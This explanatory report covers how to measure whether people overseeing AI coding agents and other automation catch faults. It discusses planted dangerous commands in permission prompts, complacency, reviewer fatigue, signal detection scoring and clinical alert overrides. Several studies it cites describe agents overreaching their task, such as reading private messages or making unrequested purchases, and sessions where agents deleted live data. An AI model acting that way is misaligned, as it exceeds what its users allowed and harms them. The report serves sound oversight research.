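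A company deciding whether to drop manual approval for such changes would need a different test. It could plant commands in its own developers' work on its own systems, then compare developers asked to approve every request with developers shown only the few riskiest. The second group might do much better than 13.6%, because they would see fewer prompts and have more reason to take each one seriously.

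### Evidence from outside the experiment

Anthropic has some evidence from real work that supports this. It had an AI model grade the harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

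These were real projects with real stakes, which answers one objection to the experiment. But users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions. If each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode ones, auto mode would have produced about seven cases of serious harm against six in manual mode, despite its lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

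Outside commentators have mostly accepted the human result as reported. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) repeated the figures without an independent test. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer, wrote on his weblog that he "absolutely" believed auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He asked for more independent confirmation of a different claim, about how well auto mode resists instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or file.

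Independent researchers have planted other kinds of fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in ways that were easy to miss. The researchers tracked where participants looked and what they did, and asked how well they thought they had done. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some made only generic checks or never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and others had that evidence but misread it. Because these participants had already checked the work, an instruction to review it would not have helped them much.

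*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) raises a similar problem with tools meant to help reviewers. In its user studies, people checking the work of a computer-use agent missed small but important errors. A redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Operators asked whether such a display had improved their checking would probably have said yes.

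These studies support the broader finding that people miss planted faults, but they don't replicate the 13.6% figure, which seems to depend heavily on the task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a simulation in which people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond their request, though seven of the 18 actions they saw were of this kind.

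## Measuring automation complacency

To show that an operator was complacent, a tester needs a standard for how much checking the system's error rate and the consequences of a fault justify, and evidence that the operator checked less than that. A missed planted fault is not enough, as Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise automated systems, argued in 2000. An operator with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once, so she will miss some faults even if she divides her attention sensibly.

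### How much checking is enough

A simple standard for judging complacency at a permission prompt compares the time it takes to read a command with the average time that reading it saves. Suppose a developer needs 30 seconds to read a command properly, reading always reveals a dangerous one, and the damage from running a dangerous command takes 40 hours to repair. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, reading each one saves an average of 0.24 minutes (2,400 ÷ 10,000), or about 14 seconds, which is less than the reading takes, so skipping it is reasonable. If one in 500 of the commands that delete live data is dangerous, reading each of those saves an average of 4.8 minutes, and a developer who skips them is complacent.

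For longer pieces of work, the reviewer also has to decide how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a formula for this. If a draft contains a fault, finding it takes κ (kappa) minutes on average, and the chance of not having found it yet falls exponentially. A fault that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair, and one that gets through costs c minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of faulty drafts, q, is above a threshold:

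threshold = κ ÷ (c − R)

Above the threshold, the best checking time is:

checking time = κ × ln(q ÷ threshold)

The first minute of checking has about a q ÷ κ chance of finding a fault, and finding one saves c − R minutes. Each further minute saves less time on average, because the reviewer has probably already found any fault that was there. She should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute on average.

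In Lijo's example, κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, which gives a threshold of about 0.85%. The table applies his formula to four error rates.

| Share of drafts with a fault | Recommended checking time | Faults that still get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | All |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 17% |
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 4% |

If one draft in twenty is faulty, a reviewer who follows the standard exactly will still miss 17% of the faults. A reviewer who spends only one minute on each draft is complacent, but she still has an 18% chance of finding any given fault, so a test with one planted fault could pass her and fail a colleague who follows the standard. The catch rate should also fall as the AI system improves, because it is then worth checking less.

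A complacent reviewer can look more productive. Suppose she believes 2% of drafts are faulty when the true figure is 20%. She saves about 12 minutes per draft, but ten times as many faults get through. Including the time spent dealing with those faults, Lijo's formula gives a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft.

The standard depends on accurate inputs. To justify not checking at all in Lijo's example, a company would first need to check 352 drafts in a row carefully and find no faults, to be 95% confident that the error rate was below the threshold. It also has to decide whose costs to count. A developer who skips a check saves her own time, while a customer may pay for the damage, so the company should set c rather than leave it to her. The logarithmic formula assumes a particular pattern of detection, and Lijo found that it fails under other plausible patterns.

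Lijo is an independent researcher, and his only experiment used an AI reviewer instead of people, so it doesn't show whether people respond the same way. When he told the reviewer that the system drafting the briefs was ten times more accurate than it really was, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It then let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true error rate.

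### The flight simulator experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provides the best-known evidence of complacency in people. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They performed a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The researchers measured how well participants detected the routine's failures.

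The routine's reliability was the percentage of malfunctions that it detected. This stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than those with variable reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

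The second result suggests that participants could recognise the failures but were attending to the other tasks. Similarly, a developer who only answers permission prompts in a quiet room may do much better than she would at her desk, so testers of AI procedures should plant faults while operators do their usual work.

The experiment doesn't answer Moray and Inagaki's objection, because it measured missed failures without setting a standard for how often participants should have looked. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to supply one in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They calculated the optimal way to divide attention in a multi-task flight simulation and compared it with data from earlier research. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the others, as one would expect if they were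 complacent. But they became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson concluded was inconsistent with complacency.

In their model, the best way to divide attention doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is, whereas in Lijo's, a less reliable system needs longer checks. The same operator could be complacent by one model's standard and not by the other's, so a tester has to choose a standard before collecting data and explain the choice.

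Experienced staff need testing too. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also found that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

### Rare faults

People also miss more faults when faults are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and usually study it by asking people to search pictures for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when 1% did. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, even trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible.

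In much of the older vigilance research, people watched for signals that soon disappeared. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening tasks, the image stays until the person moves on. A permission prompt also stays until the developer answers it, so the prevalence effect is probably a better guide to how developers respond to prompts than Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention.

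A higher miss rate for rare faults doesn't prove complacency either. With Lijo's example costs, a reviewer who followed his formula would miss less than 2% of faults if half the drafts were faulty, and about 85% if 1% were. The cause of the misses is more informative. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) examined how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes another cause, which is that people get used to answering "absent" and do so too quickly. A developer who clicks "approve" as soon as a prompt appears may have formed a similar habit.

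The prevalence effect makes realistic tests difficult to design. To estimate a miss rate of about 30% to within ten percentage points, a tester needs around 81 independent faults. Operators would have to judge 162 items if half are faulty, 8,100 if 1% are faulty, and 810,000 if one in 10,000 is faulty.

Planting more faults makes the test more efficient but changes the behaviour it measures. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried for reducing people's tendency to miss rare targets, including having people search in pairs and making them respond more slowly. The only method that increased detection of rare targets was adding short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also increased false alarms. A company that plants dozens of faults in a week and tells developers their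 scores may therefore find that they catch a higher proportion of faults, and wrongly block a higher proportion of sound work, than in an ordinary week.

Faults were far more common in Yan's simulation than in Anthropic's test, which may also explain part of the gap between their catch rates. The two studies differed in many other ways, so we can't tell how much this contributed. But any report of a catch rate should give the share of items that were faulty.

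### Following 71 silent defects

People can also miss faults because they check poorly rather than too little. *Looks Fine to Me* followed 36 people, most of whom rated their Python skills as intermediate, through six short programming tasks with an AI agent. Each participant was due to receive two correct functions, two with a silent defect and two with a visible failure. The code had to pass automated checks before participants could submit it, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Code with a silent defect passed the checks, while code with a visible failure did not and had a comment explaining the problem.

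In one task, the agent wrote a function to add up a gym member's charges. The function's silent defect was that it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

The researchers measured perceived, behavioural and effective oversight separately. For perceived oversight, participants rated their thoroughness and their confidence in the result from 1 to 5 after each task. For behavioural oversight, the researchers recorded actions such as reading the code, returning to the requirements or running extra tests. Effective oversight meant finding and fixing the defect.

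One participant did nothing on a final silent-defect task, which left 71 for analysis. The table shows how far participants got.

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All silent-defect tasks | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required automated checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

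Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, at least one by reading the code, bringing the total fixed to 28 (39%). If a company's rule had been "check the agent's work before handing it over", a tester who counted any extra check would have reported 92% compliance, although 61% of the defects remained unfixed.

Participants failed to fix 43 defects, but they skipped extra checking entirely in only six of those cases. In 23, they made only generic checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its own work. In five they tested for a plausible but different problem, in another five they misread revealing evidence, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. The first two groups of cases might reflect complacency, but the last two probably reflect a lack of skill or understanding.

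More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A company that wants to measure complacency should therefore first check that its operators can find the planted fault when told to look for one. If an operator can't, they need training or someone else should do the review.

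The choice of defect also had a large effect. Participants fixed the refund defect in nine of 12 tasks, but only one of 12 fixed a defect that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. A company that tested its staff with only one of these defects would have reported a catch rate of 75% or 8%, depending on which it used.

By a strict standard, the study doesn't establish how many participants were complacent, because it didn't specify the consequences of missing a defect. One participant reported making less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes". That may have been sensible in a laboratory, where a missed defect wouldn't cause any gym member to be billed incorrectly.

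### What happened after a failure

Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and their success with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks in the second round, but they were better at recognising defects. They may have learned from the feedback, become more familiar with the tasks, or started to suspect a trap, as one participant reported doing. The first round is therefore the better guide to what people do when they don't expect a planted fault.

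Visible failures seemed to have a much briefer effect. When a silent defect immediately followed a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects (50%). When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). A single success might be enough to make people relax again.

The evidence for this is weak. Only six people supplied the 11 later tasks, and even if the tasks were independent, a 95% confidence interval for one success in 11 runs from about 0.2% to 41%. If the warning had just worn off, success should have returned to about 39%, the overall rate at which participants fixed silent defects, instead of falling to 9%. Catch rates were also about 40% whether the silent defect came before or after a visible failure. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they made many comparisons, and they too consider the result only suggestive.

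A larger test could fairly easily settle whether vigilance fades over repeated prompts. The tester would show every developer an obviously bad command, then plant a subtle one after a randomly chosen 1, 5, 20 or 50 ordinary prompts. If vigilance fades, the catch rate should fall as the number of ordinary prompts rises.

### Which measures tracked detection

Planting faults is laborious, so a measure that reveals poor checking during ordinary work would be useful. *Looks Fine to Me* compared several candidate measures on silent-defect tasks.

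| Measure | Defect fixed | Defect not fixed | Did it track detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes | Yes |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% | Yes |
| Self-rated thoroughness (out of 5) | 4.14 | 3.49 | Yes, when comparing the same person's tasks |
| Confidence in the first round (out of 5) | 4.30 | 4.12 | No |
| Typing rate and cursor movement | Similar | Similar | No |
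| Eye fixations per minute | 147 | 167 | Not reliably |
| Heart and breathing measures | Similar | Similar | No |

Time on task includes the time participants spent repairing a defect after they found it, so some of the five-minute difference may be a result of detection rather than its cause. A tester could avoid this by measuring the time until the operator first questions or accepts the output. The problem is smaller with permission prompts, because refusing a command takes no longer than approving it.

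Pauses in typing probably include time spent reading and thinking. Software that measures employees' activity by keystrokes could therefore rate the most careful reviewers as the least active. But participants might also have paused to wait for the agent or look at their phones, so a pause is only weak evidence of checking.

Participants' confidence was almost useless as a sign of success. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they failed to fix a silent defect. Seeing their first-round results didn't make their confidence noticeably more accurate. A company that surveys operators about their confidence in their reviews would learn very little about how many faults get through.

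Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing one person's tasks with each other. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Participants who generally gave themselves high ratings didn't check more than those who gave low ones, so a manager couldn't use the ratings to rank staff. Participants also gave the ratings after the task, so finding a defect may have convinced them that they had been thorough.

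The eye-tracking results contradicted each other. Overall, participants who fixed a defect moved their eyes between points less often, but when the researchers compared tasks by the same person, fixing a defect went with more frequent eye movements. The smart glasses' pulse signal was too noisy to use. A wristwatch gave usable heart and breathing data, but these mostly showed that participants became calmer during the session. The measurements covered whole tasks, so they could have missed a brief lapse. Even so, a company has little reason to buy eye trackers or heart monitors for this purpose, especially since they are intrusive.

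### Review fatigue in public code repositories

Laboratory sessions last an hour or two, but complacency may take months to develop. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who each reviewed at least ten code changes that AI agents had proposed to public repositories. They analysed 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025 and compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviewers' experience to 0.79 in the last tenth.

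Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains this pattern. They found that approvals increased with a reviewer's experience more than with the date, and that the proposed changes didn't get smaller. But they acknowledge they had no direct measure of the code's quality. Developers updated the agents during 2025, and if the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it.

The agents' code may have improved, which could also explain the fall in comments, because better code gives reviewers less to comment on. Between January and June, approvals of human-written changes in the same repositories fell from 37.8% to 29.1%. General fatigue should have made reviewers more lenient with those changes too, so the difference suggests that reviewers came to trust agents in particular. The study can't show whether better code justified that trust.

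Waiting times are also ambiguous. The median time between a proposed change and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes the time the change spent in a queue. Reviewers may have read each change more quickly because they had more to read.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest measuring whether people disagree with an agent less often as they tire. But disagreement could also fall because the agent's work improved, so experts would need to judge a sample of that work, as they could with past permission prompts. The sample should include early and late changes, with the dates and original decisions hidden from the experts. If 10% of changes were faulty in both periods, but reviewers caught 60% of the faulty ones early and only 40% late, better code couldn't explain the increase in approvals.

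Even then, the reviewers might have had too much to do. If 5% of drafts are faulty, Lijo's standard recommends 8.9 minutes of checking for each draft. A reviewer with 20 drafts a day would need about three hours, but one with 60 would need nearly nine, and her checking would fall short of the standard however conscientious she was. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem oversight saturation and warns that it can exist long before anything visibly fails.

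A company could separate some of these causes with an experiment based on one that Lijo proposes. It would tell a randomly chosen half of its reviewers the agent's measured error rate and the typical cost of a missed fault, then compare how long each half spent checking and how many planted faults each caught. If the informed reviewers checked for longer and caught more, the others had probably been underestimating the risk. If the two halves did not differ, the company could reduce the workload for half of each group and see whether either measure changed.

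## Measuring override errors in both directions

A test that plants only faults would give a perfect score to an operator who refuses every permission prompt. A test that also includes sound items has four possible outcomes.

| | Operator stops the item | Operator lets the item through |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty or unauthorised item | Catch | Miss |
| Sound and authorised item | False block | Correct approval |

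Misses and false blocks are both override errors, but which of them overrules the system depends on whether the system recommended the action or warned against it. An operator overrules an agent by refusing its command, so a false block overrules an agent that was right. A doctor overrules a computer's warning about a prescription by going ahead, so a miss overrules a warning that was right. It is simpler to score errors by whether the item was allowed or blocked.

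### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well an operator recognises dangerous commands from how readily she refuses commands in general. It assumes that each command gives her an impression of danger. Dangerous commands tend to give a stronger impression, but some look routine, and some safe ones look alarming. She refuses a command when the impression passes a threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more dangerous commands but also blocks more safe ones.

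Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how different the two kinds of command look to the operator. The criterion, c, measures where she sets the threshold.

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-block rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-block rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the operator can't tell faulty items from sound ones. She leans towards approving if c is positive and towards refusing if it is negative.

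| Operator | Catch rate | False-block rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0 |
| Lenient | 50% | 4.6% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Strict | 95.4% | 50% | 1.7 | −0.8 |
| Muddled | 80% | 60% | 0.6 | −0.5 |

The lenient operator recognises danger as well as the balanced one does, and may only need to be told how much damage a missed command can do. The muddled operator needs training or a clearer prompt. Catch rate alone hides this difference, because it makes the muddled operator look as good as the balanced one and much better than the lenient one.

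Overall accuracy can hide the same difference. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of AI-assisted decisions usually measure accuracy and agreement with the AI, and so don't detect when an aid's design shifts people's threshold. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs. Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection, and point out that a badly designed interface or too little time can keep an overseer from noticing the relevant cues. A low d′ may therefore result from the interface rather than the overseer's ability.

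The best threshold depends on how common faults are and what each error costs. If p is the share of items that are faulty, the standard result is:

best c = ln[((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false block ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d′

Suppose a developer has a d′ of 1.8, each dangerous command she misses takes 40 hours to repair, and each safe command she blocks wastes five minutes. If one command in 100 is dangerous, she should block about half of the safe commands to catch 96% of the dangerous ones. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, she should block only about 0.5% of the safe commands, and she will catch about 22% of the dangerous ones.

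The formulas don't give a finite d′ for an operator with a perfect record, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, used a common correction in such cases. It adds 0.5 to the number of catches or false blocks and 1 to the number of items. Near the extremes, the corrected d′ depends partly on the length of the test. A developer who catches all 5 planted faults and approves all 20 sound commands has a d′ of about 3.4, while the same perfect record on 50 faults and 200 sound commands gives about 5.1.

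### A permission study with 113 people

Yan measured both kinds of error. In the study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day that included a trip to the airport. The assistant took or proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the task, such as booking the ride to the airport. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond the task, and Yan calls these overreach. Each participant worked under one of three arrangements.

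- Per-action approval: the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- Automated review: a language model let eight actions run and passed ten to the participant.
- User-written rules: before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

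| | Per-action approval | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment ended. Among the 94 people from the original random assignment, the gap between the rules and per-action approval groups was 25 points.

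The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, the rules blocked 31 and allowed 15. Participants were prompted about the other 199 and approved 133 of them. Even for private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked only overreach, which they couldn't have known when they wrote the rule.

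It is less clear why they approved so readily. With their own rules, participants approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% under per-action approval. Some of that gap could come from selection, because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so the more permissive people answered them. But selection can't explain the lower overall blocking rate, since that rate (39.6%) includes the actions that "never" rules stopped. People may have felt that writing rules had made the assistant safer, or they may have approved out of habit. Some changed their minds. Before the day began, participants had answered questions about similar actions. Where they had answered "never" but later set the rule to "ask", they approved 24 of 56 overreach actions.

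The 53.9% under automated review also reflects human decisions. The model passed all seven overreach actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. A company that reads the figure as the model's catch rate would blame the model for the participants' mistakes.

Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three arrangements, so asking them whether they felt in charge would not have revealed the difference in protection.

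### Working out d′ from the results

Under per-action approval, participants completed 94.1% of the necessary actions, so their false-block rate was 5.9%. That gives:

d′ = z(59.6%) − z(5.9%) ≈ 0.24 − (−1.56) ≈ 1.8

The criterion is about 0.7, so the operators leaned towards approving. They could clearly distinguish overreach from necessary actions, but still approved two in five of the overreach actions.

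The 1.8 is approximate because it pools people who may have used different thresholds. Suppose two people each have a d′ of 2. One is strict, with a catch rate of 97.7% and a false-block rate of 50%, and the other is lenient, with rates of 50% and 2.3%. Their pooled rates are about 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only about 1.3. A tester with enough trials per person should calculate d′ for each person and average the results, but seven overreach actions per person are too few.

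The false-block rate and d′ also depend on which sound items are counted. Participants with automated review completed 96.9% of the necessary actions, so the participants and the model together had a false-block rate of 3.1% and a d′ of about 2.0. But the participants saw prompts for only three of the 11 necessary actions, and the model could not block anything itself, so all the false blocks must have come from those three prompts. That makes the participants' own false-block rate about 11% and their d′ about 1.3. The 1.3 isn't directly comparable with the 1.8, because the model had already removed most of the easy approvals.

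Yan also labelled actions by what the task required, which is not always what a participant would want. Under per-action approval, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many of them may have wanted it to. Only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the airport call raises the catch rate from about 60% to about 68%. A company can reduce this ambiguity by planting actions that break a written rule, so that the right answer doesn't depend on the operator's preferences.

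### Why 59.6% is so far above 13.6%

Each of the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's study encountered one planted command during a coding session, and together they stopped 13.6% of the commands. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas some of the overreach in Yan's study looked helpful, so one might have expected a higher rate than in Yan's study. At least four differences between the studies could explain why it was lower.

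One is the prevalence effect, which should have been much weaker in Yan's study because seven of the 18 actions were bad. A participant who had just refused to let the assistant read her bank transactions had reason to watch the next request, while Anthropic's testers had no such warning.

The task differed too. Yan told participants, "Your job is to make decisions as it acts", and gave them nothing else to do. Anthropic's testers were there to write code, and the prompts interrupted them.

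Coding may also encourage habits that Yan's participants didn't have. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that 61% of surveyed developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported doing so more often than others for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports, but they suggest that developers who review code carefully or work on high-stakes systems don't always review approval prompts carefully.

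Finally, Yan described each action in plain language, with the amount or recipient, and put the technical name behind an icon. "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" is hard to misread, while a hurried developer could skim a shell command with the same effect and miss the deletion among the abbreviations and file paths.

Signal detection can narrow down the explanation, but Anthropic didn't publish the share of safe commands that testers refused. If the testers had the same d′ as Yan's participants, a catch rate of 13.6% would imply that they refused only about 0.2% of safe commands. They would have been able to recognise danger but extremely reluctant to refuse. If they refused 3% of safe commands, about the share of all prompts that Claude Code users reject, their d′ was only about 0.8, which would mean they often failed to recognise the danger or didn't look. More information about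 the stakes might help in the first case, and clearer or fewer prompts in the second.

A company could test the explanations on its own developers by changing one thing at a time. Half the developers, chosen at random, would see the planted command as code, and the rest would see it in plain words. The company could then repeat the test with more planted commands, or with developers who had no other work to do.

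### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have studied override errors for longer, because prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. Much of this software uses fixed rules rather than AI, but a doctor who sees a warning faces a similar choice to follow or override it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews research on how often doctors override these alerts, why they do so, and whether they are right to. It notes that many studies have found frequent overrides.

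A high override rate is as ambiguous as a high approval rate, because many alerts are not worth following. In an emergency department study, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, the software produced 39,286 alerts for 374,133 medication orders. Reviewers read the medical records behind 382 of the alerts and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant, so a doctor who ignored all 382 would have been right about 93% of the time. The researchers had chosen 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, expecting these to be less relevant, so the share of relevant alerts may well be higher among all alerts.

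To find out whether an override was appropriate, researchers generally go back to the patient's record. Their methods can be combined into four steps.

1. Define an override. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* used a separate definition for each type of alert. For a dose alert, the doctor overrode it if she left the dose and the number of days unchanged. For a drug interaction, she overrode it if she ordered both drugs.
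2. Draw a sample. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys, used 300 overrides. It took 200 from the prescribers with the most overrides and 100 from the rest.
3. Judge each case against written criteria. In the kidney study, a researcher extracted the relevant facts from the record, a physician then reviewed the case, and a third reviewer helped to resolve disagreements. The reviewers didn't know how often each prescriber overrode alerts, which kept a prescriber's reputation from influencing them.
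4. Measure how well the reviewers agree, usually with Cohen's kappa.

Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two reviewers who each judge 90% of overrides appropriate would agree 82% of the time by chance, so an actual agreement of 95% gives a kappa of (0.95 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.72. The kidney study reported an excellent kappa of 0.93, but if the physician relied on facts the researcher extracted, both would have missed anything the researcher left out.

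Reviewing only the overrides reveals only one kind of error. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, set out to judge whether both the alerts and the overrides were appropriate. The emergency department study also included 182 alerts that doctors had not overridden. Calculating a catch rate requires such a sample.

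Suppose doctors override 9,000 of 10,000 alerts, and reviewers find that 90% of the overrides were appropriate. The reviewers also find that 600 of the 1,000 alerts doctors followed were right and 400 were wrong.

| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert was right | 600 | 900 | 1,500 |
| Alert was wrong | 400 | 8,100 | 8,500 |

The doctors stopped only 600 of the 1,500 prescriptions that should have been stopped, a catch rate of 40%, and their false-block rate was 4.7%. The table still leaves out harmful prescriptions that triggered no software warning. Reviewers would need to check a sample of orders without alerts to find those.

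### Physicians and wrong AI advice

When an AI system recommends a diagnosis, a physician can err by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of the first error. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

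Physicians with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The physicians with flawed recommendations also put the correct diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. These averages cover all six cases, only three of which were altered. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the adjusted difference in reasoning scores for the altered cases was about 28 points.

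Random assignment makes it likely that the errors caused the loss. But the trial doesn't show how often physicians rejected good advice. The physicians with error-free recommendations still put the wrong diagnosis first in 9.5% of cases. Some of them may have overruled ChatGPT, and others may never have consulted it.

Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The loss in a real clinic might be smaller or larger, since the experiment used no actual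 AI product and wrong suggestions were common.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measures both how often physicians adopted a language model's correct advice and how often they resisted its incorrect advice. Forty-six physicians were 70.8% accurate when answering questions without help and 82.6% accurate with the model. When they thought at least one cited source supported the model, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time and resisted incorrect advice 35% of the time. When they thought no cited source did, those rates were 34% and 92%.

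*Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows how to score such results using signal detection. Accepting correct advice counts as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. Only cases where the person first disagreed with the AI count, because someone who already agreed had nothing to accept. The physicians' d′ was about 1.0 without a supporting source (34% hits, 8% false alarms) and about 0.35 with one (77% hits, 65% false alarms). The sources made them more willing to accept advice and seemingly worse at telling good advice from bad. However, the physicians themselves rated the sources, so those who already found an answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously.

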